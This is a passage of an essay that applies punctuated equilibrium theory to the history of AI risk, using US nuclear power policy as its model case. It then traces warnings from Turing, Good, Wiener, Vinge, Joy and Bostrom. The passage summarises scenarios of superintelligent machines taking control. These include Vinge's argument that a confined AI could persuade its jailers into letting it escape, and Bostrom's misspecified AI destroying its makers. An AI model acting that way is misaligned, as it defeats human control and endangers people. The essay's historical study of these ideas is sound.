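# Punctuated equilibrium, policy images and venue shifts in the history of AI risk

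## How the theory explains long stability and sudden change

Punctuated equilibrium theory explains why public policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes fast. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed it in the early 1990s. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that barely change for a long time and then change quickly. In politics, the long period of stability is the equilibrium, and the short period of large change is a punctuation. Baumgartner and Jones traced both to the way people commonly understand an issue and the institutions that have authority over it.

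The history of AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control or causes catastrophe, follows a similar pattern. The warning is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them, at some stage, to take control. In 2023, the British government brought 28 countries together at Bletchley Park to discuss such dangers. Philosophers, machine-learning researchers, technology companies and governments each took up the subject in a burst, after years of mostly leaving it alone.

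Better machines explain some of this change, and much of it after 2022. But philosophers were already building their arguments in the 2000s, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. The basic worry, that a machine cleverer than its makers might not do what they want, changed much less over the decades than the kind of people who took it seriously. A theory about policy images and institutions might help explain why its audience changed.

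### Limited attention

The theory starts from a limit on attention. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who also helped to found AI research, argued that people and organisations decide with limited time, information and mental capacity, a condition he called bounded rationality. A person can consciously attend to about one thing at a time, but a government can attend to more by dividing up the work. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes thousands of issues going forward at once, each within its own specialist community of agency officials, legislative subcommittee members and interest groups, an arrangement known as parallel processing. The specialists bargain and adjust, so policy does move, but in small steps that few people outside notice.

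Congress and the president, by contrast, take up high-profile issues one or a few at a time (serial processing), with reporters and the wider public watching. Most issues never reach them. Those that do usually get there because new people have become interested, and policy can then change much more than it would have if left to the specialists.

A shift of attention can make policy change abruptly rather than proportionately because, as Jones argued in 1994, decision-makers rarely weigh all sides of a question together. They focus on one aspect of it. A legislator may want both cheap electricity and safe towns in her district. While she thinks of a reactor as a source of cheap power, she votes for it. If the discussion turns to accidents, she may vote against the next one, even though her preferences are the same and the reactors may be no more dangerous than before. A legislature full of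 people like her can reverse itself in a few years without anyone changing their mind about what matters.

### Policy monopolies

Somebody always has a reason to complain about a policy, so inattention alone would not keep it stable for decades. Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for the arrangement that keeps such complaints from changing the policy. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993, second edition 2009), their main book, defines a policy monopoly as having two parts. One is an institutional structure that makes policy on the issue and limits who may take part. The other is a powerful supporting idea tied to a value that nobody in politics can easily oppose, such as progress, economic growth, patriotism or fairness.

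The work's good public image and the specialists' control over it protect each other. As long as the public associates the work with progress, outsiders have no reason to interfere, and as long as only approved specialists take part, few insiders have any interest in describing the work another way. The experts tell critics that they are not qualified. They say that the questions are highly technical, or that their decisions have few effects on society, or that the effects are neutral or unavoidable. Baumgartner and Jones cite bankers who say that their lending follows neutral rules, doctors who point to accepted medical practice, and a military that claims to be the best judge of the nation's defence needs.

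Paul Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) describes some quieter ways to keep outsiders from getting involved. Insiders may present the problem as largely solved, with only the implementation left, or as too dull to bother with. They also keep their disputes private. A group that loses an argument could appeal to a wider audience, but that would dilute its own influence along with everyone else's, so it usually accepts the loss and waits for the next dispute.

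The outcome is negative feedback, meaning responses that damp pressure for change. Baumgartner and Jones compare this to a thermostat in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. When the temperature drops, the heating comes on and the room returns to its earlier temperature. In politics, a protest brings a small concession, or a rival group pushes back, and policy settles close to where it was.

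Few policy monopolies are complete. The tightest one Baumgartner and Jones describe is American river development in 1949, where the Army Corps of Engineers, congressional committees, local politicians and the main interest groups all wanted the same projects. Civil aviation in the late 1950s was already a looser arrangement. By the mid-1970s the political scientist Hugh Heclo was writing about "issue networks", loose collections of interested people who often disagreed. A true monopoly is therefore one end of a range, and it takes evidence to judge how close a given arrangement comes to it.

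### Images, venues and positive feedback

A policy image is the way people commonly understand an issue, a mixture of facts and emotional appeal. Most issues can have several images. Cairney's list for smoking includes health, employment, customs revenue, nuisance and civil liberties. A government that thinks of tobacco mainly as a health problem restricts it, while one that thinks of it mainly as an industry supports it. Opponents of a policy can therefore challenge it by drawing attention to other facts, without showing that its defenders have theirs wrong. *Agendas and Instability* argues that challengers can win without changing their adversaries' opinions, provided that the new understanding reaches people who had previously taken no interest.

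Those people bring in new venues, which are institutions that handle an issue, each with its own members, language and rules about what counts as a good reason. Suppose the chair of a congressional subcommittee on water has never had anything to say about electricity. Once someone describes power stations as a threat to rivers, she claims jurisdiction and holds a hearing. Her witnesses talk about rivers, because that is what her committee deals with, and reporters who cover the hearing write about rivers too. The coverage strengthens the new image, and a state government or a court then finds its own reason to step in. Each step makes the next more likely through positive feedback, in which responses to a change amplify it and attention draws more attention.

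American crime policy in the late 1960s went through such a spiral. Baumgartner and colleagues plotted press coverage of crime, the proportion of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it, and found that the three began to move together. Congress passed a major crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was also rising, and riots had broken out in many cities. The researchers decline to name any one measure as the primary cause because, they argue, each fed the others. That is candid, but a theory in which every factor drives the others is hard to disprove, so it needs evidence about which change came first.

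People who are losing in one venue often take their issue to a different institution in the hope of a better reception, which Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. In the 1960s, environmental groups unhappy with the regulatory decisions of one branch of the federal government appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which among other things gave such groups better access to another venue, the courts. A campaign can start in a small venue. Most of the action that led to the American tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, came out of legal theories that the attorney general of Mississippi promoted. Venue shopping is usually less calculated than the name suggests. Baumgartner and Jones, in a later description that Cairney cites, say it is often trial and error.

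A small event can set off a punctuation. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate this with an example from physics, in which grains fall slowly and steadily onto a small pile of sand. Most of the resulting landslides are small and a few are huge, even though the grains are all much alike. On this view, the size of a trigger is a poor guide to the size of the change. Sudden change depends on whether an issue's image and venues are already shifting in a way that can reinforce each other.

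Afterwards attention moves elsewhere, but the new agencies, statutes and committee jurisdictions stay. They form the next equilibrium, and the next challengers have to deal with them.

Baumgartner and colleagues note that reaching the top of the political agenda is a precondition for a major policy punctuation but does not guarantee one, because opponents often weaken reform at the decision stage. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs wrote that people tend to discover a problem with alarm and expect to solve it quickly, then learn what a solution would cost, lose heart and turn to something else. He therefore thought that public attention was only weakly linked to policy. Later research that Cairney reviews suggests a somewhat stronger link, since peaks of concern have tended to coincide with lasting reorganisations of government. Hearings, speeches and headlines are therefore evidence only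 of an opening for change, and demonstrating a punctuation requires evidence of changed rules, budgets or institutions.

### Enthusiasm and criticism

Attention to something can rise because people have come to believe in it or to fear it, and the institutions that remain afterward are very different in the two cases.

Policy monopolies form in a wave of enthusiasm, when politicians become convinced of the value of a new policy or technology, create bodies to promote it, and leave the details to experts. Serious opposition is often missing. Baumgartner and Jones stress this because an older school of political science had assumed that whenever one group mobilised, a rival group would mobilise against it. In the cases they studied, governments sometimes made decisions that lasted for decades with almost nobody opposing them.

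Monopolies break up in waves of criticism, when the people they have shut out widen the conflict until outsiders join in. The idea goes back to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that the losers of a private quarrel have good reason to make it public. Political scientists call it a "Schattschneider mobilisation" when criticism drives the change and a "Downsian mobilisation", after Downs, when enthusiasm does. American nuclear power, the case that Baumgartner and Jones worked out most fully, went through both within about thirty years.

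### US civilian nuclear power

After the Second World War, Congress put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of the atomic energy programme and had the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversee it. The committee, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had exclusive jurisdiction over all bills and resolutions on nuclear matters, civilian and military, and exclusive access to the secret information on which its decisions rested. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the authority to legislate. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) records that the new Atomic Energy Act, which President Eisenhower signed in August 1954, created a private nuclear industry. The AEC now had an industry to encourage. According to *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of the early regulation, it also had the main responsibility for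 protecting the public from that industry's accidents and radiation until 1975.

The supporting image of nuclear power was very positive. Baumgartner and Jones opened the 1991 proposal for their book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, by describing how Americans in 1955 believed that "atoms for peace" would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. The government did much to start this wave of enthusiasm. Once the programme was under way, public and press attention fell, and private companies, the AEC and a few congressional committees took over the details.

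A 1982 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that the joint committee and the Commission had a symbiotic relationship and made many of the basic decisions behind closed doors before announcing them to the public. The committee was aggressive and expansionist, and it exercised its power largely by means other than legislation. As a result, Congress never passed a law committing the country to nuclear power as its principal source of electricity. The insiders had not needed such a law, but they had none to point to when the argument became public.

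The break began in the late 1960s with criticism from several groups, including some nuclear scientists, who were much harder to dismiss as unqualified than the environmentalists and local activists who raised the same safety concerns. The critics found a venue in the AEC's own licensing procedure, which allowed the public to petition for a hearing on a proposed reactor. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critical researchers, came to intervene against the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts. Intervening was demanding because the AEC required anyone who did so to take part fully as a party to the case, in proceedings that could last many months. The group asked a young economist to organise the work and filed its petition a few hours before the deadline.

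One issue in that dispute shows how an image can change while the facts stay the same. The AEC had allowed utilities to build reactors ever closer to large cities because this saved money on transmission lines. People who saw nuclear power as cheap electricity thought this was sensible, while people who were thinking about accidents saw a hazard being placed next to a great many homes.

Press coverage turned next. By the 1970s attention was rising, and negative articles had begun to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees then took an interest, and what they heard became more critical. The rules of Congress help explain how these committees became involved. Strict rules decide which committee may consider a bill, but a chair has much more freedom to hold a hearing with no bill attached. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in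 Congress*, analysed every committee hearing on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and drug abuse from 1945 to 1986. They argue that ambitious chairs use hearings without bills to stake a claim to new issues and to force rival committees to take action they would otherwise avoid. Which committee holds the hearing also matters. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed a series of issues through the committees and found significant bias in particular committee venues.

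In 1971 a federal appeals court also ruled that the AEC had failed to apply the National Environmental Policy Act properly when it licensed reactors. Congress then broke up the Commission. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission dealt with safety, while a separate agency took over research and development. In 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of ending "subsystem collapse". In a 1991 article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, they defined it as a change in organisation that lets interests with no general sympathy for an industry intrude on its policy in critical ways, and said that it can occur in degrees.

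The reorganisation also changed which arguments the regulator could consider. Atomic Insights, a blog that advocates nuclear power, complains that the new regulator may consider only the hazards of nuclear energy and radiation, and may not weigh them against the danger of having too little electricity or against the older, dirtier coal plants that might run if a reactor does not. The blog also presents the reorganisation as an attempt to hinder the industry. But its complaint illustrates very well how a punctuation outlasts the excitement that caused it, because the new regulator could not consider an argument that had carried great weight in the old venue.

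The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the best-known event in the story, happened in March 1979. By then the press had turned against nuclear power, and the Commission and the joint committee no longer existed. The accident became the lasting symbol of the new image, but it cannot have caused these earlier changes.

Baumgartner and Jones established the order of events mostly by counting. They used the *Readers' Guide*, an index of popular magazines, and the *New York Times* to measure how much coverage an issue received each year, which tracked attention, and whether the coverage was favourable, which tracked its image. They used a commercial index of congressional documents to find which committees held hearings and when, and an encyclopedia of associations to track the growth of interest groups. They also collected stock prices, data on regulation and "reality checks", their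 term for figures on the underlying social or economic problem, to test the objection that policy changed simply because the problem did. The 1991 proposal covered eight issues in this way, and in *Studying Policy Dynamics* Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson count nine in the finished project. The analysis was deliberately simple and consisted of comparing long time series side by side.

The series show the order in which things changed, which is weaker evidence of cause than it seems. The number of unfavourable articles is only an indirect measure of what people believed. Between 1972 and 1982, construction costs also rose steeply and demand for electricity weakened. Both gave utilities good reasons to cancel reactors, regardless of press coverage. The two explanations are hard to separate because stricter safety rules and longer hearings make reactors more expensive.

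French governments kept building nuclear plants through the same period. By about 2000 they had cancelled only two, and France drew more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while the American share had never passed 20 percent. The comparison is rough because France had less fuel of its own, but it suggests that critics achieve more where they have many venues to try. The American collapse was also limited, and existing reactors kept running. Cairney points out that the costs of the nuclear programme took about twenty years to become clear, and by the time opinion turned, the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily.

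### Applying the theory to AI risk

Baumgartner and Jones define a venue as a place where people make authoritative decisions, such as a government department, a congressional committee or a court. Before 2023 almost no government body handled AI risk. Government policies on AI dealt mainly with research funding, economic competition and separate harms such as bias and job loss. On a strict reading of the definition, AI risk had hardly any venues for most of its history, and the theory would apply only to the last few years.

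The theory can still be useful if one distinguishes two kinds of venue. A decision venue, such as a legislature, agency or court, can make binding choices. A company is also a decision venue when it decides about its own products. This matters for AI because companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. An expert venue, such as a university department, journal or scientific conference, can only confer recognition, for example by publishing a paper, hiring its author or inviting her to speak.

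Much of the theory also applies to expert venues, whose members share a language and firm views about what counts as a good reason. Reviewers at a philosophy journal will consider an argument about machines that do not exist yet if its steps are valid. Those at a machine-learning conference are more likely to ask for an experiment or a theorem. The same warning can therefore do well in one venue and badly in the other, so people who want to move it between them have a strong incentive to restate it. This is venue shopping, or close to it, though they are seeking respectability rather than a ruling.

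Other parts of the theory fit AI risk less well. No institution had exclusive jurisdiction over the future of machines, so a small circle of specialists could dominate the subject but could not keep others out. Negative feedback also took a different form. Critics of nuclear power faced deadlines, procedural burdens and a committee with sole authority, whereas a researcher who worried about AI in 1995 was more likely to meet indifference or amusement. Finally, nuclear power began with a strong monopoly that critics later broke, while no authority was in charge of AI risk at the start. Its early turning points were therefore cases in which the issue gained an institutional venue for the first time, which the theory does less to explain.

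With those allowances, one can put the same three questions to each period:

1. What was the image? That is, how did people describe the danger, which facts did they put in front, and what feeling went with them?
2. Which venue held the issue, and could it make binding choices or only confer recognition?
3. What kept the issue there, or moved it? The candidates include a new image, a deliberate search for a better audience, money, and progress in AI itself, which might have moved the issue whatever anyone said about it.

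## 1950s to 1990s: machine danger as fiction and forecast

For most of the twentieth century, people met dangerous machines mainly in fiction. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", ends with robots killing almost the whole human race. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) took similar stories to much larger audiences. A few scientists warned of the danger in earnest, but journalists tended to treat their warnings as another version of these stories. U.S. News & World Report opened *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, its interview with the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, by asking whether computers with human-like brains were "just science fiction". *The Mind in the Machine*, a Time essay from the early 1980s, moved from a factory robot that had crushed a man in Japan to Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), then to Čapek and Isaac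 Asimov.

### Forecasts of machines that outgrow their makers

Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel of local academics discussed each guest's talk. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so he thought they would end up in control, as in *Erewhon*. Historians still debate how seriously he meant this. The text appeared in print only after his death in 1954.

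In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in *Advances in Computers*, an annual volume of technical surveys. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good assumed, but did not show, that each improvement would not make the next one much harder to find.

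Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make it docile. Most of the paper is about how brains and machines might store meaning. Its opening sentence claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998 Good had come to think that "survival" in that sentence should be replaced with "extinction".

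Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar forecast from trends in computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict that personal computers would match it in about 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he expected machines to match human reasoning by about 2040 and eventually to displace humanity. He looked forward to this because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. University presses published both books for general readers.

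Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more worried. In March 1993 he told a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in Ohio that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave two reasons to doubt that anyone could prevent it. First, confinement would fail. Vinge argued that a prisoner under house arrest who thought a million times faster than the jailers could surely, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Second, automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

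Good and Vinge had between them stated much of what later writers would argue about. But they presented the danger as a forecast, one striking feature of a future that might also be wonderful, and none of the four men asked any institution to take specific action. Their audiences also had little authority over computing. NASA helped pay for Vinge's symposium but did not regulate software. The radio panel and the aerospace meeting were expert venues, but they could do little for an idea's standing among AI researchers.

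### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener had a much better platform. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, published his warning in May 1960. He had first given it as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main counterexample was a checkers program. Its programmer chose the factors it considered, such as the value of pieces gained or lost, and the program adjusted the weight of each factor by comparing the games it had won with those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape"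 the completely effective control of their makers.

Wiener then argued that people might in principle be able to understand everything a machine did but, like a driver who sees a wall only after hitting it, understand it too late to intervene. He thought this especially dangerous in machines that carry out instructions literally. Someone who programmed a bottle factory for maximum productivity might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An army might train a machine on war games whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, and the machine could then win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt need to make certain that they have given it the aim they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

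Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning who had written IBM's checkers program and worked for the company, replied in September, also in *Science*. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he answered that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by following the programmer's rules, and that it can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

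Samuel's reply was a good answer to part of Wiener's article. Wiener had also compared machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and had written that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was drawing nearer. Samuel, who had written a checkers program that adjusted its own weights, was better placed than anyone to say that it showed no sign of wanting to dominate people.

The bottle factory, however, does not need a will to ruin its owner. It does exactly what he specified, but he specified the wrong thing. If a machine can only produce what people put into it, it will also reproduce their mistakes. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" make the problem harder, since a programmer may approve of a goal without foreseeing the steps a machine will derive from it. Tracing the machine's intentions back to a human being also did not answer the point about speed.

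Samuel developed his position in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article by the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964). According to the article, Samuel held that his program beat him only through perfect memory, accuracy and speed. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine would have, so people would necessarily stay on top. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. But he guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Today's leading AI systems are not copies of the brain, but they are closer to this exception than to the machines Samuel had in mind, because they are large neural networks that engineers train on examples instead of instructing step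 by step.

Samuel did not change his view. In draft comments on an early paper by Wiener, who had died in 1964, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later writing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and his fears largely unjustified. In the same draft he agreed with Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger from machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in any independent will. The bottle factory is a good example of that danger. The two men were closer on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

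The exchange did work as negative feedback. A famous scientist raised an alarm in a leading journal, and within about four months Samuel, the expert best placed to judge his main example, denied it in the same journal. The denial also reached the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline reporting that IBM experts saw no threat from electronic brains. IBM sold computers, so it had an interest in such headlines, but Samuel was probably sincere, since he was still making the argument two decades later at Stanford.

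At least one of Wiener's setbacks came from editing problems rather than resistance. In 1949, according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, the *New York Times* invited him to write about the coming machine age. The editor rejected his first two drafts, then asked for a copy of the first so that he could combine them. Wiener said this was impractical, and the article did not run.

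### A useful technology that might not work

Researchers presented AI as a way to delegate work to machines. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called it "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as an attempt to find ways for machines to solve problems that people should, in fairness, be able to delegate. From the early 1960s, ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded much of the work at the leading American laboratories and gave their directors considerable freedom to choose projects.

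Some of these researchers made forecasts as bold as Good's. Burck reported that Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and thought that intelligent problem-solving machines might well dominate the coming era. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by this in 1964. To Minsky and Simon, these were research goals. They differed from Wiener less in what they expected machines to do than in how they felt about it. New facts alone may not change this emotional part of a policy image.

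Burck's response to a later warning shows how the image of computers as useful could absorb criticism. David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had argued in *Science* that people would let computers make decisions whose aims nobody could fully specify, and that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck conceded that they had a valid point. But he called their case one-sided because it rested on supposition and not on experience, a standard that no warning about a technology that does not yet exist could meet. He also took the warning itself as evidence that people would heed it, and added that a business which handed its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors.

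The most heated public disputes about AI in these years were over whether it could succeed at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the mid-1960s that computers could not reproduce important parts of human thinking. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay preserved on the website The Daily Papert, the MIT researcher Seymour Papert called Dreyfus's conclusions banal and accused him of looking for arguments in areas about which he had "neither sensitivity nor knowledge". Telling critics that they are unqualified is a standard defence of a policy monopoly, but Papert was defending AI's promise. If Dreyfus was right, there was also much less reason to fear the machines.

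In Britain the sceptics won. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He saw value in automating practical tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He criticised the work meant to connect the two, especially building general-purpose robots, where he found that results had fallen far short of the promises. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods which work on toy examples fail on real ones.

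British funding for AI shrank to a few universities. In the United States, Congress pressed ARPA to fund only research with a direct military use, so the agency also reduced its support for AI. A second boom in the 1980s, built on "expert systems" that applied rules taken from human specialists, collapsed around 1987. Researchers came to call such slumps "AI winters".

After that, the main complaint researchers had to answer was that AI did not work. A warning about machines too clever to control assumed the success that funders doubted, and from a laboratory trying to regain their trust, it would have sounded like another exaggerated promise. Researchers therefore had a reason to avoid the subject even if they agreed with Good, though it is hard to know how many did. Everyone else had a sensible reason to ignore it too, because there was little a regulator could usefully have done given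 the machines of 1975 or 1990.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

The best measurement of AI's public image covers the end of this period and the years after it. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016; conference publication 2017), Fast and Horvitz searched the more than 3 million articles that appeared in the *New York Times* between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found more than 8,000 that mentioned AI. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films.

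Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. The link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, while coverage was falling. Fear of losing control of AI was rare in the 1980s, but its share of AI articles had more than tripled by the last years of the study. Fast and Horvitz gave no exact year for this rise, but one of their examples is a 2009 report on computer scientists debating limits on research, a debate Horvitz had helped organise.

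The finding about loss of control is based on limited data. The researchers counted only 231 mentions in thirty years, and they accepted a label if just one of three workers had applied it. When they checked that rule on another concern, military uses, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. A paragraph about a film could also count as a mention. The broad pattern of hopeful coverage, with fear of losing control a minor theme until late, does not depend on these details. For the decades before 1986, the researchers had only article summaries. Of those from 1956 onwards, just 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots, at first mostly in connection with missiles and later with space.

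### Bill Joy and the missing institution

One could fairly object that none of this was an equilibrium. Baumgartner and Jones wrote about policies that people had made and defended. No government had a policy on AI risk before 2000, so there was nothing to keep stable, and negative feedback isn't needed to explain the long silence.

Governments did respond to fears that machines would take jobs. The Wilson Quarterly describes automation as a hot topic among policymakers and the press in the middle of the century, and in 1964 Congress set up a national commission on automation and the economy. Governments also had an AI policy of a kind, in that they funded research, which specialists ran and a hopeful image of AI helped to support. Lighthill's report upset that arrangement in Britain, much as punctuated equilibrium theory would predict, but it did so because the research had disappointed,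 not because it seemed dangerous. AI risk itself seems to have been mostly neglected, with an occasional argument. Samuel and Burck did push back against warnings, but a handful of rebuffs over four decades is weak evidence of a system that suppressed the issue.

The two explanations predict different responses to a prominent warning. If defenders were keeping the issue off the agenda, they should have fought the warning hard. If no institution was available to take up the issue, the warning should have attracted plenty of attention and then faded.

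In April 2000, Bill Joy warned about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a long essay in *Wired* magazine. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so it was hard to dismiss him as ignorant or hostile to technology. He argued that these technologies differed from nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He took his picture of intelligent robots largely from Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and expected computers powerful enough for such robots by about 2030. Unlike most of the earlier forecasters, he made a specific proposal, which was that scientists give up some lines of research altogether, with inspections like those for weapons treaties.

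Newspapers in several countries covered Joy's essay, and he debated Kurzweil and Moravec at Stanford that spring. Many people disagreed with him, including John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology. They replied that he had left out how societies adapt to and restrain new inventions. But no agency or company had to defend a position on intelligent robots, and none took up his proposal.

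Nanotechnology fared differently. President Clinton had announced a national nanotechnology programme only months before Joy's essay appeared. When Congress put the programme into law in 2003, it ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. Joy was not the only person who had raised such fears, so the study cannot be credited to him alone. But worries about nanotechnology could be attached to a programme with a budget and a statute, while AI risk had no programme of its own and entered the law as a topic in a nanotechnology study.

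## 2000 to 2014: philosophers turn the danger into an argument about existential risk

Bill Joy had grouped intelligent machines with nanotechnology and genetic engineering as technologies that scientists might have to give up. In 2002 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom included all three in a longer list of ways humanity's future could end, along with nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Good and Vinge had made forecasts that people could dismiss if they found them silly, but even someone who thought superintelligent machines unlikely could have a reason to study them as a risk.

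Over the next twelve years, philosophers broke the forecast into premises that a critic could accept or reject separately. A few also found institutions that would pay them for this work.

### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A person can recover from a car theft and a country from a recession, but a people may not recover from genocide. Existential risks are global and terminal, which Bostrom defined as threatening to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. He argued that people could not learn to manage these risks by trial and error, as they usually do with dangers, because they would not get a second chance after the first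 error.

Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth on his list of sudden disasters, which he ranked roughly by probability. It came after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that everyone is living in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He admitted that the simulation might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless someone refuted the argument for it. A government department would be unlikely to set its priorities by that rule, but the rule is ordinary in philosophy, and AI risk benefited from it.

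The entry on AI was a single paragraph, in which Bostrom warned that people might mistakenly give a superintelligent machine goals that lead it to destroy them. If someone told it to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant computer, killing the person who asked. Wiener's bottle factory posed the same danger on a smaller scale, and neither case requires malice. But Bostrom also recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could help people deal with other dangers, especially nanotechnology. He thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, a figure he called his subjective opinion.

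Bostrom's first audience was futurists. In a note in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he explains that the paper expanded a talk at one of the institute's gatherings. The institute promoted nanotechnology, and the journal that published the paper had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Academics still came to treat the paper as a founding text. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) date the academic study of existential risk to it and list the books that followed, including ones by the astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner.

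### The expected-value argument

Bostrom next argued that reducing these risks should come before almost everything else. His argument used expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) began by estimating how many people the future could hold. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain shows that the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. A more cautious estimate, with ten billion biological humans around each star, gives 10²³.

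On these figures, even the cautious estimate means that each second of delay in settling the stars costs more than ten trillion possible lives. That looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion because a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. A simplified version of his calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a successful future would last a billion years and be worth one unit of value per year:

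- Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million units of expected value.
- Delaying it by one year costs at most one unit.

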